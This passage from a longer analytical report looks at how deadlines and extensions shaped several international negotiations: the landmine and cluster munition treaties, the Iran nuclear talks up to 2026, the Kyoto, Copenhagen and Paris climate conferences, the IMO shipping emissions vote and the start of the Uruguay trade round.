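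However, some of this restraint predated the treaty. The American moratorium on exporting mines dates from 1992, and Clinton said in September 1997 that the country had already stopped producing and selling them. But he announced his search for alternatives and a proposed 25% increase in money for clearance in the same speech in which he refused to sign. The treaty probably strengthened a policy already under way.

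The United States then loosened its policy under the pressure of war. President Joe Biden approved transfers of mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use some types of banned mines without geographic limits.

Other countries outside the treaty showed less restraint. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and both the army and its opponents use them widely in Myanmar. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to the demining charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country is in the treaty, and together they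 had half of the casualties. These figures do not measure the treaty's effect, because they include homemade mines and unexploded shells, and Syria's number rose mainly because people were returning home after the war.

For cluster munitions, the difference between members and outsiders is much clearer. Nobody has confirmed any use, production or transfer by a country since it joined the treaty. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, five outsiders used them: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine at least five shipments of cluster shells through Germany, which is a member, between July 2023 and April 2024, according to Humanity & Inclusion. Israel's case suggests that the stigma may have had some effect for a time. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but production has since resumed under a three-year contract with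 the US Defense Department.

Most of these counts come from organisations that campaigned for the treaties. Others can check their records of attacks and factories fairly easily. Their belief that the treaties restrained non-members is harder to test, because many non-members had little need for the weapons while they avoided them. The members' record has the same problem, since countries that expected to need cluster munitions had a reason not to join.

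Governments disagree about this too. When the landmine treaty's members met in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the departing states, while others denied that mines had any military value relative to the harm they cause. The final report expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

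### Speed against membership

Clinton argued in 1997 that the world would never solve the landmine problem until the producers stopped making and selling mines. He promised to seek a global ban in the Conference on Disarmament, starting with exports, but the conference never produced one. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did join the CCW's revised landmine rules, but Russia has still used mines extensively in Ukraine. For both weapons, slower negotiations that included the major powers led to weak rules or none. If the willing states had waited, they would probably have ended up without their treaties and still not have brought in the others.

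In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban in 2017, and 122 states voted to adopt one on 7 July that year. None of the nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined since the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

The absence of major powers matters more when few countries have the weapon. Dozens of governments owned landmines, and those that joined the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million, which helped people even though Russia did not join. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and it has not led to the destruction of any warheads. Proposals to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers face the same problem to the extent that only a few countries lead in building them.

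## Repeated extensions: the Iran nuclear talks

Supporters of the landmine ban could go ahead without the governments that disagreed, but the talks on Iran's nuclear programme needed both sides, because they aimed at a bargain between Iran and the countries whose sanctions were damaging its economy. When the two sides missed a deadline, they had to extend it or give up. They extended it five times between July 2014 and July 2015 and then reached a deal. In 2025, President Trump gave Iran 60 days to accept a new deal, and Israel attacked Iran just after the 60 days ended.

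### The interim deal of 2013

Iran uses centrifuges to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a few per cent fuels power stations, and at about 90 per cent it can make a bomb. Six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) wanted to keep Iran well short of a weapon, while Iran wanted sanctions lifted.

Richard Nephew, who negotiated for the United States, recalled in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (2026) that the negotiators realised early on that they could not settle everything at once, and that bad luck or a hostile outsider might wreck the talks before they finished. They decided to reach a smaller deal that would give them time to negotiate a larger one.

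The result was the Joint Plan of Action of 24 November 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5%, to dilute or convert its stock of 20% enriched gas, to halt progress at its main nuclear sites and to admit inspectors daily. In return, the powers stopped trying to reduce its oil sales further, suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars, released some of its frozen money and promised no new nuclear sanctions. The terms took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, until 20 July, and were "renewable by mutual consent", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*. The parties aimed to finish a full agreement and begin carrying it out by 24 November 2014.

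### The extensions of 2014

The negotiators had hoped to finish by the July deadline, but they had not agreed on how many centrifuges Iran could keep. Iran had about 10,200 in operation and opposed any cut, according to Davenport in *Iran, P5+1 Extend Nuclear Talks*. They had made progress on the Arak reactor and the Fordow enrichment plant, as Sanger (2014) reported in *Negotiators Agree to Extend Iran Nuclear Talks Four More Months, Diplomats Say*. US Secretary of State John Kerry said they had a draft text covering the main issues.

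By November the negotiators still disagreed about centrifuges and the order in which the powers would lift sanctions. Kerry spoke of "real and substantial progress", but the negotiators published no details of it. This time they split the extension into four months for a political agreement and three for the technical annexes. The seven-month extension surprised many people because it gave opponents so long to organise, according to the Arms Control Association's *P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, December 2* (2014).

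Each extension kept the interim deal in force, and the two long ones added to it.

| Date missed | New date | New limits on Iran | Relief for Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2014 | 24 November 2014 | Turn 25 kg of 20% enriched powder into reactor fuel; dilute its gas enriched to 2% or less | $2.8 billion over four months |
| 24 November 2014 | 30 June 2015 | Turn another 35 kg into fuel; stop advanced centrifuges from reaching new stages of testing; accept twice as many visits to centrifuge workshops | $700 million a month |
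| 30 June, 7 July and 10 July 2015 | 7, 10 and 13 July 2015 | None announced | Existing sanctions relief continued |

Kerry defended the first extension by saying that Iran would get no more money in those four months than in the previous six. He was right about the total, but the monthly rate stayed at $700 million.

The November limits on centrifuges came out of a dispute over the interim deal, which allowed Iran to continue its "current" research. That month UN inspectors reported that Iran had begun feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge model called the IR-5, and the two sides disagreed about whether the deal allowed this. Iran agreed to stop, and the extension then explicitly banned the practice, as Davenport (2015) described in *Iran, P5+1 Continue Talks in Geneva*. Renewing the deal gave the negotiators a chance to fix this ambiguity.

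### Why waiting was tolerable

Without an interim deal, Iran could have used each delay in the talks to install more centrifuges, and the powers could have used it to tighten sanctions. Either side might then have decided that it would do better by waiting, or that it could not wait. The interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, removed most of that risk. Inspectors found Iran in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Extension of the Iran Nuclear Talks and the Joint* (2014), and President Obama said that, for the first time in a decade, Iran's programme had not advanced.

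In the earlier worked example, a government whose disagreement outcome is nearly as good as a deal has little reason to make concessions. Both sides could tolerate waiting under the interim deal, but each still seems to have had much to gain from a final agreement. Most of Iran's oil money remained frozen, and Iran kept thousands of centrifuges that it could speed up again if the talks failed.

Critics thought Iran was under too little pressure. In November 2014 the Republican senators Lindsey Graham, Kelly Ayotte and John McCain called for more sanctions alongside the extension, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that only economic pressure had brought Iran to negotiate. An earlier bill by Senators Robert Menendez and Mark Kirk would have imposed sanctions if the talks produced no agreement, making the target date something like an ultimatum. Netanyahu may well have been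 right about why Iran negotiated, but new sanctions would have broken US commitments under the interim deal, and Iran could then have dropped its own.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Talks* (June 2015) argued that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, believed Obama needed a deal more than Iran did, so every further day of talks encouraged Iran to ask for more. It also stated that the interim deal had returned "tens of billions of dollars" to Iran. But at $700 million a month, the released funds came to about $12 billion over 17 months, so the larger figure must include other benefits or be too high.

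### Lausanne and the review law

The negotiators missed the end-of-March date for a political agreement by two days. On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, they announced the main terms. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges to 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium, and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. According to Davenport in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, July 1*, these steps would increase the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb to more than 12 months. The limits settled the dispute that had blocked agreement in July and November. Within days, however, the governments gave conflicting accounts of other terms, and sanctions relief, inspections and research were still unresolved in late June.

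A law that took effect on 22 May required the president to submit any final agreement to Congress and barred him from relaxing American sanctions during its review. The review would last 30 days if he sent the agreement by 9 July. If he sent it between 10 July and 7 September, the review would last 60 days, probably to allow for the August recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*. A veto and an attempt to override it could add another 22 days. The law exempted extensions of the interim deal that kept the same terms, so the negotiators could keep talking without triggering a review.

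The negotiators now faced a deadline with a consequence that none of them could waive. Al-Monitor (2015) reported that they regarded 9 July as the "drop-dead date" for the Americans. People disagreed about which side the deadline hurt more. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought it should worry Iran, which wanted sanctions relief quickly, but Obama's officials also wanted to avoid giving opponents another month to campaign.

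Dennis Ross, a former American mediator in the Middle East, advised against treating the 30 June date as fixed. Ross (2015) wrote in *Don't Let the Deadline Drive the Deal* that a deadline works when both sides fear the consequences of missing it about equally. He had set one in talks between Israel and the Palestinians over the city of Hebron, when he could see how to resolve the remaining issues and only needed the two leaders to decide. But in the Iran talks, he saw the Iranians hold out until the date, offer little and count on the Americans to close the gap.

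### Five days in July

The ministers missed the 30 June deadline and then the 7 July one. On 7 July Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that fewer than ten major differences remained, including inspectors' access to Iranian sites, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Deadline for Iran nuclear deal missed, extended again*. He thought the negotiators had settled the easing of sanctions, but two days later HuffPost cited a Reuters report that they were still arguing over its pace and scope. Iran also wanted a UN arms embargo lifted, but the United States opposed lifting it.

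On 9 July Kerry told reporters, "We will not rush and we will not be rushed", and the date passed. The AP's *John Kerry Confirms Another Delay in Iran Nuclear Talks* (2015) raised the possibility that negotiators would put off the talks until September, when the review would return to 30 days.

Waiting until 8 September for the 30-day review would have gained the negotiators nothing. An agreement sent that day would have cleared review on 8 October, but any agreement sent before 9 August would have cleared its 60-day review sooner. Once the law had added the extra 30 days, each further day of talks delayed the end of the review by only one day. The remaining pressure came from having the ministers together in Vienna. Negotiators feared that if they went home they would lose momentum and have to reopen settled points, as had happened after earlier rounds.

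The negotiators concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July, five days after the congressional date and a day after the last extension ran out. Obama sent it to Congress on 19 July. Congress had until 17 September to enact a resolution of disapproval and did not do so. If he had sent it on 9 July, the review would have ended on 8 August, about 40 days earlier. Missing the date probably did not delay the agreement itself, which took effect only on 18 October, 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015). Even the longest possible review would have ended by 9 October. The negotiators may have chosen 90 days to leave time for the review.

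The outcome fits Ross's advice. The Americans showed that they would not make concessions to meet a deadline, and agreement followed within a week. But the text was nearly finished by then, and the negotiators might have reached agreement at about the same time without the law. The review date may have brought the ministers back to Vienna sooner, but it did not produce the last concessions.

The agreement came 359 days after the July 2014 deadline and less than eight months after the one-year target in the interim deal. It counts as step 3 on the scale by either measure, and it covered the difficult issues.

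### The 60 days of 2025

Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade. On 7 March 2025, he announced that he had written to Khamenei proposing new talks and threatening military action if they failed. The Emirati political scientist Abdulkhaleq Abdullah said that Trump demanded in the letter that Iran end all enrichment and its support for armed groups abroad within two months.

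Nobody had made clear when the 60 days began. If they began with the announcement, they ended on 6 May, and nothing happened then. If they began with the first round of talks, in Oman on 12 April, they ended on 11 June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Tehran thought the limit unreasonable because the two sides distrusted each other and the 2015 agreement had taken many months. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists, and Iran pulled out of a sixth round of talks. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

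The 2015 agreement gave its members until 18 October 2025 to restore the old UN sanctions through a complaint to the Security Council. The sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint on 28 August and offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They reached no agreement with Iran, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

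### Whether Trump wanted a deal

There is some evidence that Trump wanted an agreement. His letter started talks that Khamenei had resisted, and Khamenei reportedly agreed to them after advisers warned that war and economic crisis could bring down the Iranian government. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, attended several rounds, and on 27 May Trump said the two sides were close. Trump also let the first possible end date pass, as he did with several tariff ultimatums that year. Israel, not the United States, attacked first.

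The terms suggest the opposite. Negotiators had taken almost 20 months to get from the interim deal to the final one, and they succeeded by letting Iran keep some enrichment. Sixty days was enough time for Iran to accept the main American demand but hardly enough to negotiate limits and inspections. Trump also didn't offer anything like the interim deal's freeze and sanctions relief, which would have made an extension tolerable. Israel, which had reportedly threatened to strike Iran's nuclear sites, had no part in the talks and no reason to wait for them.

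Trump probably wanted a deal if Iran gave in, and was willing to see Iran attacked if it did not. The public evidence can't show which he expected. An ultimatum like his can get a government to negotiate, as this one did. For the government to sign, the threatened attack has to be worse than the terms, and the government has to believe that signing will prevent it. Iran had reason to doubt that signing would prevent an attack, because the United States had already abandoned one agreement that Iran was keeping.

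### The 2026 war and memorandum

Talks resumed in February 2026, but on 28 February the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack that killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and American bases and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. The memorandum gave them 60 days, until 17 August, to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions.

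Technical teams met twice in Switzerland in late June. Iran then attacked commercial ships in the strait, the United States bombed Iran on 7 and 8 July, and Trump said the memorandum "is over", according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). The 60 days ended without an extension, MercoPress reported in *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry said that day that the memorandum had set no mandatory deadline for Tehran, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran denies memorandum with US establishes 60-day deadline* (2026).

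Like the 2013 deal, the memorandum was meant to freeze the situation while the two sides negotiated. Nephew blames its failure on its breadth and vague wording. It covered the war in Lebanon, the strait, reconstruction and sanctions as well as the nuclear programme. American officials told the public that Iran had accepted full inspections, but these were not in the text, and Iran denied accepting them. The United States promised to waive sanctions on Iranian oil and give Iran access to billions of dollars abroad, then claimed that this access was sharply limited. The 2013 text listed specific nuclear steps and set how much of its money abroad Iran could use, so the two sides could treat later problems as technical ones.

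Nephew helped write the 2013 deal and probably favors it, but the IR-5 dispute supports him on this point. He also accepts that the war makes the two cases hard to compare. Waiting hurt both countries in 2026, when the United States was blockading Iran's trade and Iran was blocking the strait. Either could also try to improve its position by force before the 60 days were up.

In November Trump suggested that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting, as Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. But Iran's security chief has repeated that its enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015 Iran agreed to ship, sell or dilute most of its stockpile.

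On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In an interview published the same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said the strait was still closed, with five or six ships a day getting through, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war.

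## Climate conferences: Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

Climate negotiators have tied their most important deadlines to particular conferences several years away, whereas the Iran negotiators set dates a few days or months ahead and moved them when they had to. The members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty, meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). They planned to finish major agreements in Kyoto in 1997, Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015, and they succeeded in Kyoto and Paris. They have never agreed on rules for voting, so they work by consensus.

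### Kyoto

The 1992 convention asked industrialised countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In April 1995 its members met in Berlin and decided that this was inadequate. The Berlin Mandate set the third COP, in 1997, as the deadline for negotiating stronger commitments from industrialised countries for the years after 2000. Developing countries would take on no new commitments.

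When the Kyoto conference opened on 1 December 1997, governments were still far apart on emissions targets. The European Union wanted cuts of 15% below 1990 levels by 2010, while the United States offered only to return to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Al Gore, the American vice-president, flew in on 8 December and told his delegation to be more flexible. The conference was due to end on 10 December, but its chief negotiator, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, kept delegates in session through that night and took them through the draft article by article. He dropped an article that would have let developing countries volunteer for targets. On 11 December the conference adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with cuts of 8% for the EU, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan.

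Both sides moved a long way in the last three days, as the deadline effect would predict. But the Clinton administration later explained that about four of the seven percentage points in the American move came from changes in how the protocol counted gases and forests.

The Kyoto Protocol covered emissions trading, which would let a country buy allowances that another did not need, in one short article that left the rules to later conferences. Delegates also put off most of the rules on forests and the penalties for missing a target. Kyoto therefore counts as step 2 on the scale, a thin agreement, although it did include the national targets.

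In 1998 governments gave themselves until the sixth COP, in The Hague in November 2000, to finish the main rules. The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia wanted credit for carbon that their existing forests and farmland absorbed. Many European ministers saw this as a way to meet emissions targets without burning less fuel. John Prescott, Britain's deputy prime minister, worked out a compromise with the Americans on the last night, but other European ministers rejected it the next morning. The Dutch chairman, Jan Pronk, suspended the conference instead of closing it, so that it could resume the following year.

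By then the United States had a new president, George W. Bush, who rejected the protocol in March 2001. The other countries settled the main rules in Bonn that July and the full text in Marrakesh on 10 November, just under a year late. The Europeans had to accept forest credits of the kind they had resisted in The Hague. The protocol could enter into force only when industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States had 36%, so without it the protocol needed Russia to reach the threshold and would have struggled to get there without Japan. Russia nearly doubled its forest allowance in Marrakesh but did not ratify until November 2004. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after Kyoto.

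A deal in The Hague might not have kept the United States in the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate had resolved, by 95 votes to none, that the country should not sign a treaty that bound it without also committing developing countries. Delegates probably could not have written the rules in Kyoto either, since they needed another four years. But postponing the rules reopened the bargain. A 7% cut with generous forest credits is a much smaller commitment than a 7% cut without them, so governments did not know in 1997 how large a commitment they had made.

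### Copenhagen

Kyoto's targets covered emissions only until the end of 2012, which gave the next round of talks a deadline. To leave time for ratification, governments meeting in Bali in December 2007 decided to reach an "agreed outcome" in Copenhagen two years later, but did not say whether this meant a treaty. They also had to negotiate on two tracks, one for new Kyoto targets and one for everything else, because the United States had stayed out of the protocol.

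By June 2009 the main draft had grown to about 200 pages, full of bracketed text that had not been agreed. At the last preparatory session, in Barcelona in early November, delegations still disagreed about emission cuts and money for poorer countries. On 15 November, three weeks before the conference opened, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, flew to a summit in Singapore and won the backing of President Obama and other leaders for giving up the target date for a treaty and seeking a political agreement in Copenhagen, with a treaty to follow later.

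More than 100 heads of state and government came for the end of the conference. Leaders usually come to such meetings to approve a nearly finished text, but officials had not produced one. On 18 December a group of about 25 countries, many with their leaders in the room, tried to write it. That evening Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, announced the deal to journalists before most delegations had seen it, and flew home. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected in the overnight session, partly because a small group had written the text without them. Without consensus, the conference only "took note of" the Copenhagen Accord.

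The Copenhagen Accord, a few pages long, recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised that rich countries would mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. It also asked governments to submit their own emission plans by 31 January 2010, and about 55 did so. The UN's climate chief, Yvo de Boer, had already called that deadline soft.

The next year, in Cancún, the conference turned most of the accord into formal decisions. Bolivia objected again, but the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto. Step 4 seems the fairer rating for Copenhagen, because most governments had wanted a treaty, and that took until 2015. More leniently, Copenhagen could be placed at step 3, late by under a year, if the Cancún decisions count as the "agreed outcome" that Bali had asked for.

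The summit probably did speed up the last stage. Leaders agreed on more in one day than their officials had in months, and a meeting of officials alone might have ended like The Hague, with unfinished drafts and a new date. But the faster process left small states out of writing the text, even though the rules let them block it.

### Paris

In December 2011, a day and a half after a conference in Durban was due to end, governments there set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement. It would have legal force, apply to every country and take effect from 2020.

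| | Kyoto | Copenhagen | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that set the date | Berlin, April 1995 | Bali, December 2007 | Durban, December 2011 |
| Time allowed | 2 years 8 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| National targets | Negotiated together | In dispute until the end | Chosen by each government |
| Result | Protocol, 11 December 1997 | Accord, "took note of" | Agreement, 12 December 2015 |
| Main rules finished | November 2001 | Not applicable | December 2018; carbon trading in November 2021 |
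| Entry into force | February 2005 | Not a treaty | November 2016 |

The biggest change from Copenhagen was a 2013 agreement that each country would decide on its own contribution and submit it before the Paris conference. This had little to do with the date, but it meant that negotiators no longer had to divide the cuts among nearly 200 countries, which they had failed to do in 2009. The idea came largely from the Copenhagen Accord, which listed plans that countries had chosen themselves, so the failed 2009 conference helped make the Paris agreement possible.

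The two largest emitters had also come closer together. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced that the United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025 and that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Other governments could no longer point to a quarrel between Washington and Beijing as a reason to wait. The approaching conference gave the two presidents an occasion for the announcement, but the 2015 date alone can't explain the months of private talks that led to it.

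Four changes did concern the date or how governments used it:

- Durban allowed twice as much time as Bali.
- Governments set earlier dates along the way. They had a full negotiating text by February 2015, ten months before the conference, and the UN set a cut-off of 1 October for including national plans in a summary. By then 147 of the convention's 196 members had submitted one, although only a handful had arrived by the first suggested date, the end of March.
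- About 150 leaders came on the opening day, 30 November, gave their ministers political backing and went home. Nobody expected them to draft anything.
- The agreement would take effect only in 2020, so negotiators had five years to finish whatever they left out. Copenhagen had to fill a gap that would open in 2012.

The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presented the final text of the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, a day after the conference was due to end. American lawyers then noticed that it said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide emission targets, where earlier drafts had "should". A binding target might have required the US Senate's consent. The secretariat treated the word as a typing error and corrected it, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

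This episode shows how much the agreement depended on leaving national targets non-binding. Countries are legally required to submit a plan every five years but not to achieve it. Many governments had wanted binding targets, so Paris belongs at step 2. The agreement did settle other disputes, including the temperature goal and a common reporting system for rich and poor countries.

### The rules that Paris left for later

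In Paris, governments also postponed most of the detailed rules, such as how countries would report their emissions and trade emission cuts. In 2016 they set a target date of 2018 for this work. They adopted most of the rules in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, a day after that conference was due to end. They could not agree on carbon trading there or in Madrid in 2019. The Covid pandemic pushed the next conference back a year, and they agreed on the main trading rules in Glasgow in November 2021. They finished the remaining details in Baku in November 2024, almost nine years after Paris.

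The delay in writing the Paris Agreement's rules did less damage than the one after Kyoto. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, before governments had written most of its rules and four days before Donald Trump won the American presidency. Governments could ratify it early because each had chosen its own target. Leaving the rules unfinished could make countries harder to compare, but it could not commit a government to a target it had not accepted. Negotiators can therefore postpone rules more safely when the rules do not determine how much each side has promised.

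Countries at the Paris conference also put off deciding how much to cut emissions in total. Instead, the agreement requires them to submit a new plan every five years, each stronger than the last, so every round has a new target date.

### The plans due in February 2025

Countries' climate pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, nine months before that year's COP in Belém, Brazil. *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (Dunne, 2025) reported that only 13 of the 195 parties filed on time, and that those that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions. EU officials said their legislative process made it "basically impossible" to be on time, Indian officials said they were in "no hurry", and Australia wanted to wait until after an election. Only five countries had met the equivalent deadline five years earlier.

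UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) gives slightly better figures. The committee counted 171 parties without a new plan in early April and six that had filed late, which implies that 18 filed on time. Its members disagreed about whether a new plan had to run to 2035, which may explain the difference.

The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said it made sense for governments to take more time to produce first-rate plans, and that the real deadline was September, when his staff would add up the results (Borenstein, 2025). The number of plans then grew as follows.

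| By | Parties that had filed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 or 18 | Official date |
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | Cut-off for the UN's summary |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | Eve of the Belém conference |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | During the next COP, in Antalya |

The April and July 2025 figures come from the committee. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reported the September figure, and Mongabay India (2025) reported the November one. The first 2026 figure is from UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), and the last is from a draft decision prepared for the Antalya conference.

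Governments responded to the summary and the conference much more than to the official date. About 14 more filed plans in the five months after 10 February, while 49 filed in the 40 days before Belém, including China and the EU, whose ministers agreed on their plan on 5 November after negotiating through the night. A government without a plan would have had to explain itself in Belém. Missing the February date had brought only a letter from the committee, which cannot punish anyone or change the date. In July 2026, 12 parties still had not filed a required plan or report and had answered none of the committee's letters, and its members could not agree on whether to name them.

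In 2015, 147 parties submitted their climate plans in time for the UN's summary, more than twice as many as in 2025. The 2015 plans were part of a deal that most governments wanted to conclude, while no agreement depended on the 2025 plans.

There is little sign that the extra time improved the plans. A UN summary of 154 of them found that they would cut emissions by about 6% by 2035, against the roughly 60% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The United States had filed on time under President Biden, but its exit from the agreement lowered the total. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) calculated that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the new round. Plans written in a hurry could have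 been weaker still, but these figures do not support the idea that governments used the time to set more ambitious targets.

### The Antalya conference of November 2026

The count of 167 plans appears in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the "Antalya pact" that governments failed to adopt. The conference in Turkey ended on 22 November, two days late, making it the longest COP so far. It was the first since 2009 to end without an overall political decision, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

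By that account, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of moving away from fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties refused a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU, which they said had threatened to walk out. They wrote for Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries, and reported that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its flaws. Both accounts may be right, since a government can want stronger wording and still be willing to sign without it. In either version, the EU and the oil exporters each preferred no pact to the other's text, and two extra days did not change that.

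The failure to agree on a pact had few immediate consequences for delegates. No earlier decision had required one, and they dealt with most other business separately. The Turkish presidency said in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* that delegates had agreed on 36 agenda items, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) described some of the main outcomes as limited or procedural. Under the convention's draft rules, an unfinished item normally goes onto the next year's agenda. One of the items carried over this way was how the convention makes decisions.

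### The vote on shipping emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by vote. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions by around 2050 and planned to adopt binding measures in the autumn of 2025. In April 2025 they approved a draft, the Net-Zero Framework. It would have limited the emissions from ships' fuel, charged ships that exceeded the limits, and put the money into a fund to help developing countries.

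Adopting the framework required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. Before the vote in October 2025, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Some of the 57 may have liked the framework and wanted more time. But if the vote on adoption had split the same way, supporters would have had 46%, so the delay may have prevented an outright defeat.

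The sides still disagreed after the year's delay. The committee met again in London on 30 November 2026, with the postponed vote scheduled for 4 December. On the opening morning, the IMO reassigned 4 December to the committee's ordinary business, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) counted the change as the second deferral. By then, some delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty under which the IMO was acting did not allow mandatory payments.

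Members approved an outline for a new text in place of the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) described it as weaker. The framework had two sets of limits, one stricter than the other. The outline begins with one set and doesn't specify when it would split into two or how strict either would be. Under the outline, instead of paying into the fund, shipping companies could invest in clean projects and earn a return on them. Members will negotiate the new text in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

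The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the issue would make it harder to write guidelines and carry out the rules afterwards (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because the rules would depend on governments to inspect ships and certify fuels. But the postponement favoured the states that wanted no charge. In the Iran talks, an interim deal restrained both sides during each extension, whereas shipowners and oil exporters gave up nothing during the IMO's year of delay. Even if members adopt a text in 2027, it will be more than a year late, which is step 4.

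The delay has also given supporters less reason to wait. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said that island states were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice. Tonga complained in a statement attached to the outline that it was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

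## Trade rounds: Uruguay and Doha

The deadline that finally worked in world trade talks came from an American law, whereas climate negotiators mostly set their own deadlines. Governments negotiate the general rules of trade in "rounds", which cover many subjects and last for years. The Uruguay Round began in 1986 with a target of four years and took a little over seven. Ministers launched the Doha Round in 2001, aiming to finish by 1 January 2005, and have never agreed that it is over. Governments made decisions by consensus in both rounds, and the United States had the same kind of law in force for most of the Uruguay Round and part of the Doha Round.

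### Brussels, December 1990

The members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement that set the rules for trade in goods, launched the Uruguay Round in Punta del Este, Uruguay. They wanted to extend the rules to services and intellectual property and to reform trade in textiles and farm products. Ministers were supposed to finish the round in Brussels in December 1990 but could not agree on agriculture, according to *Uruguay Round*, a history by the World Trade Organization.

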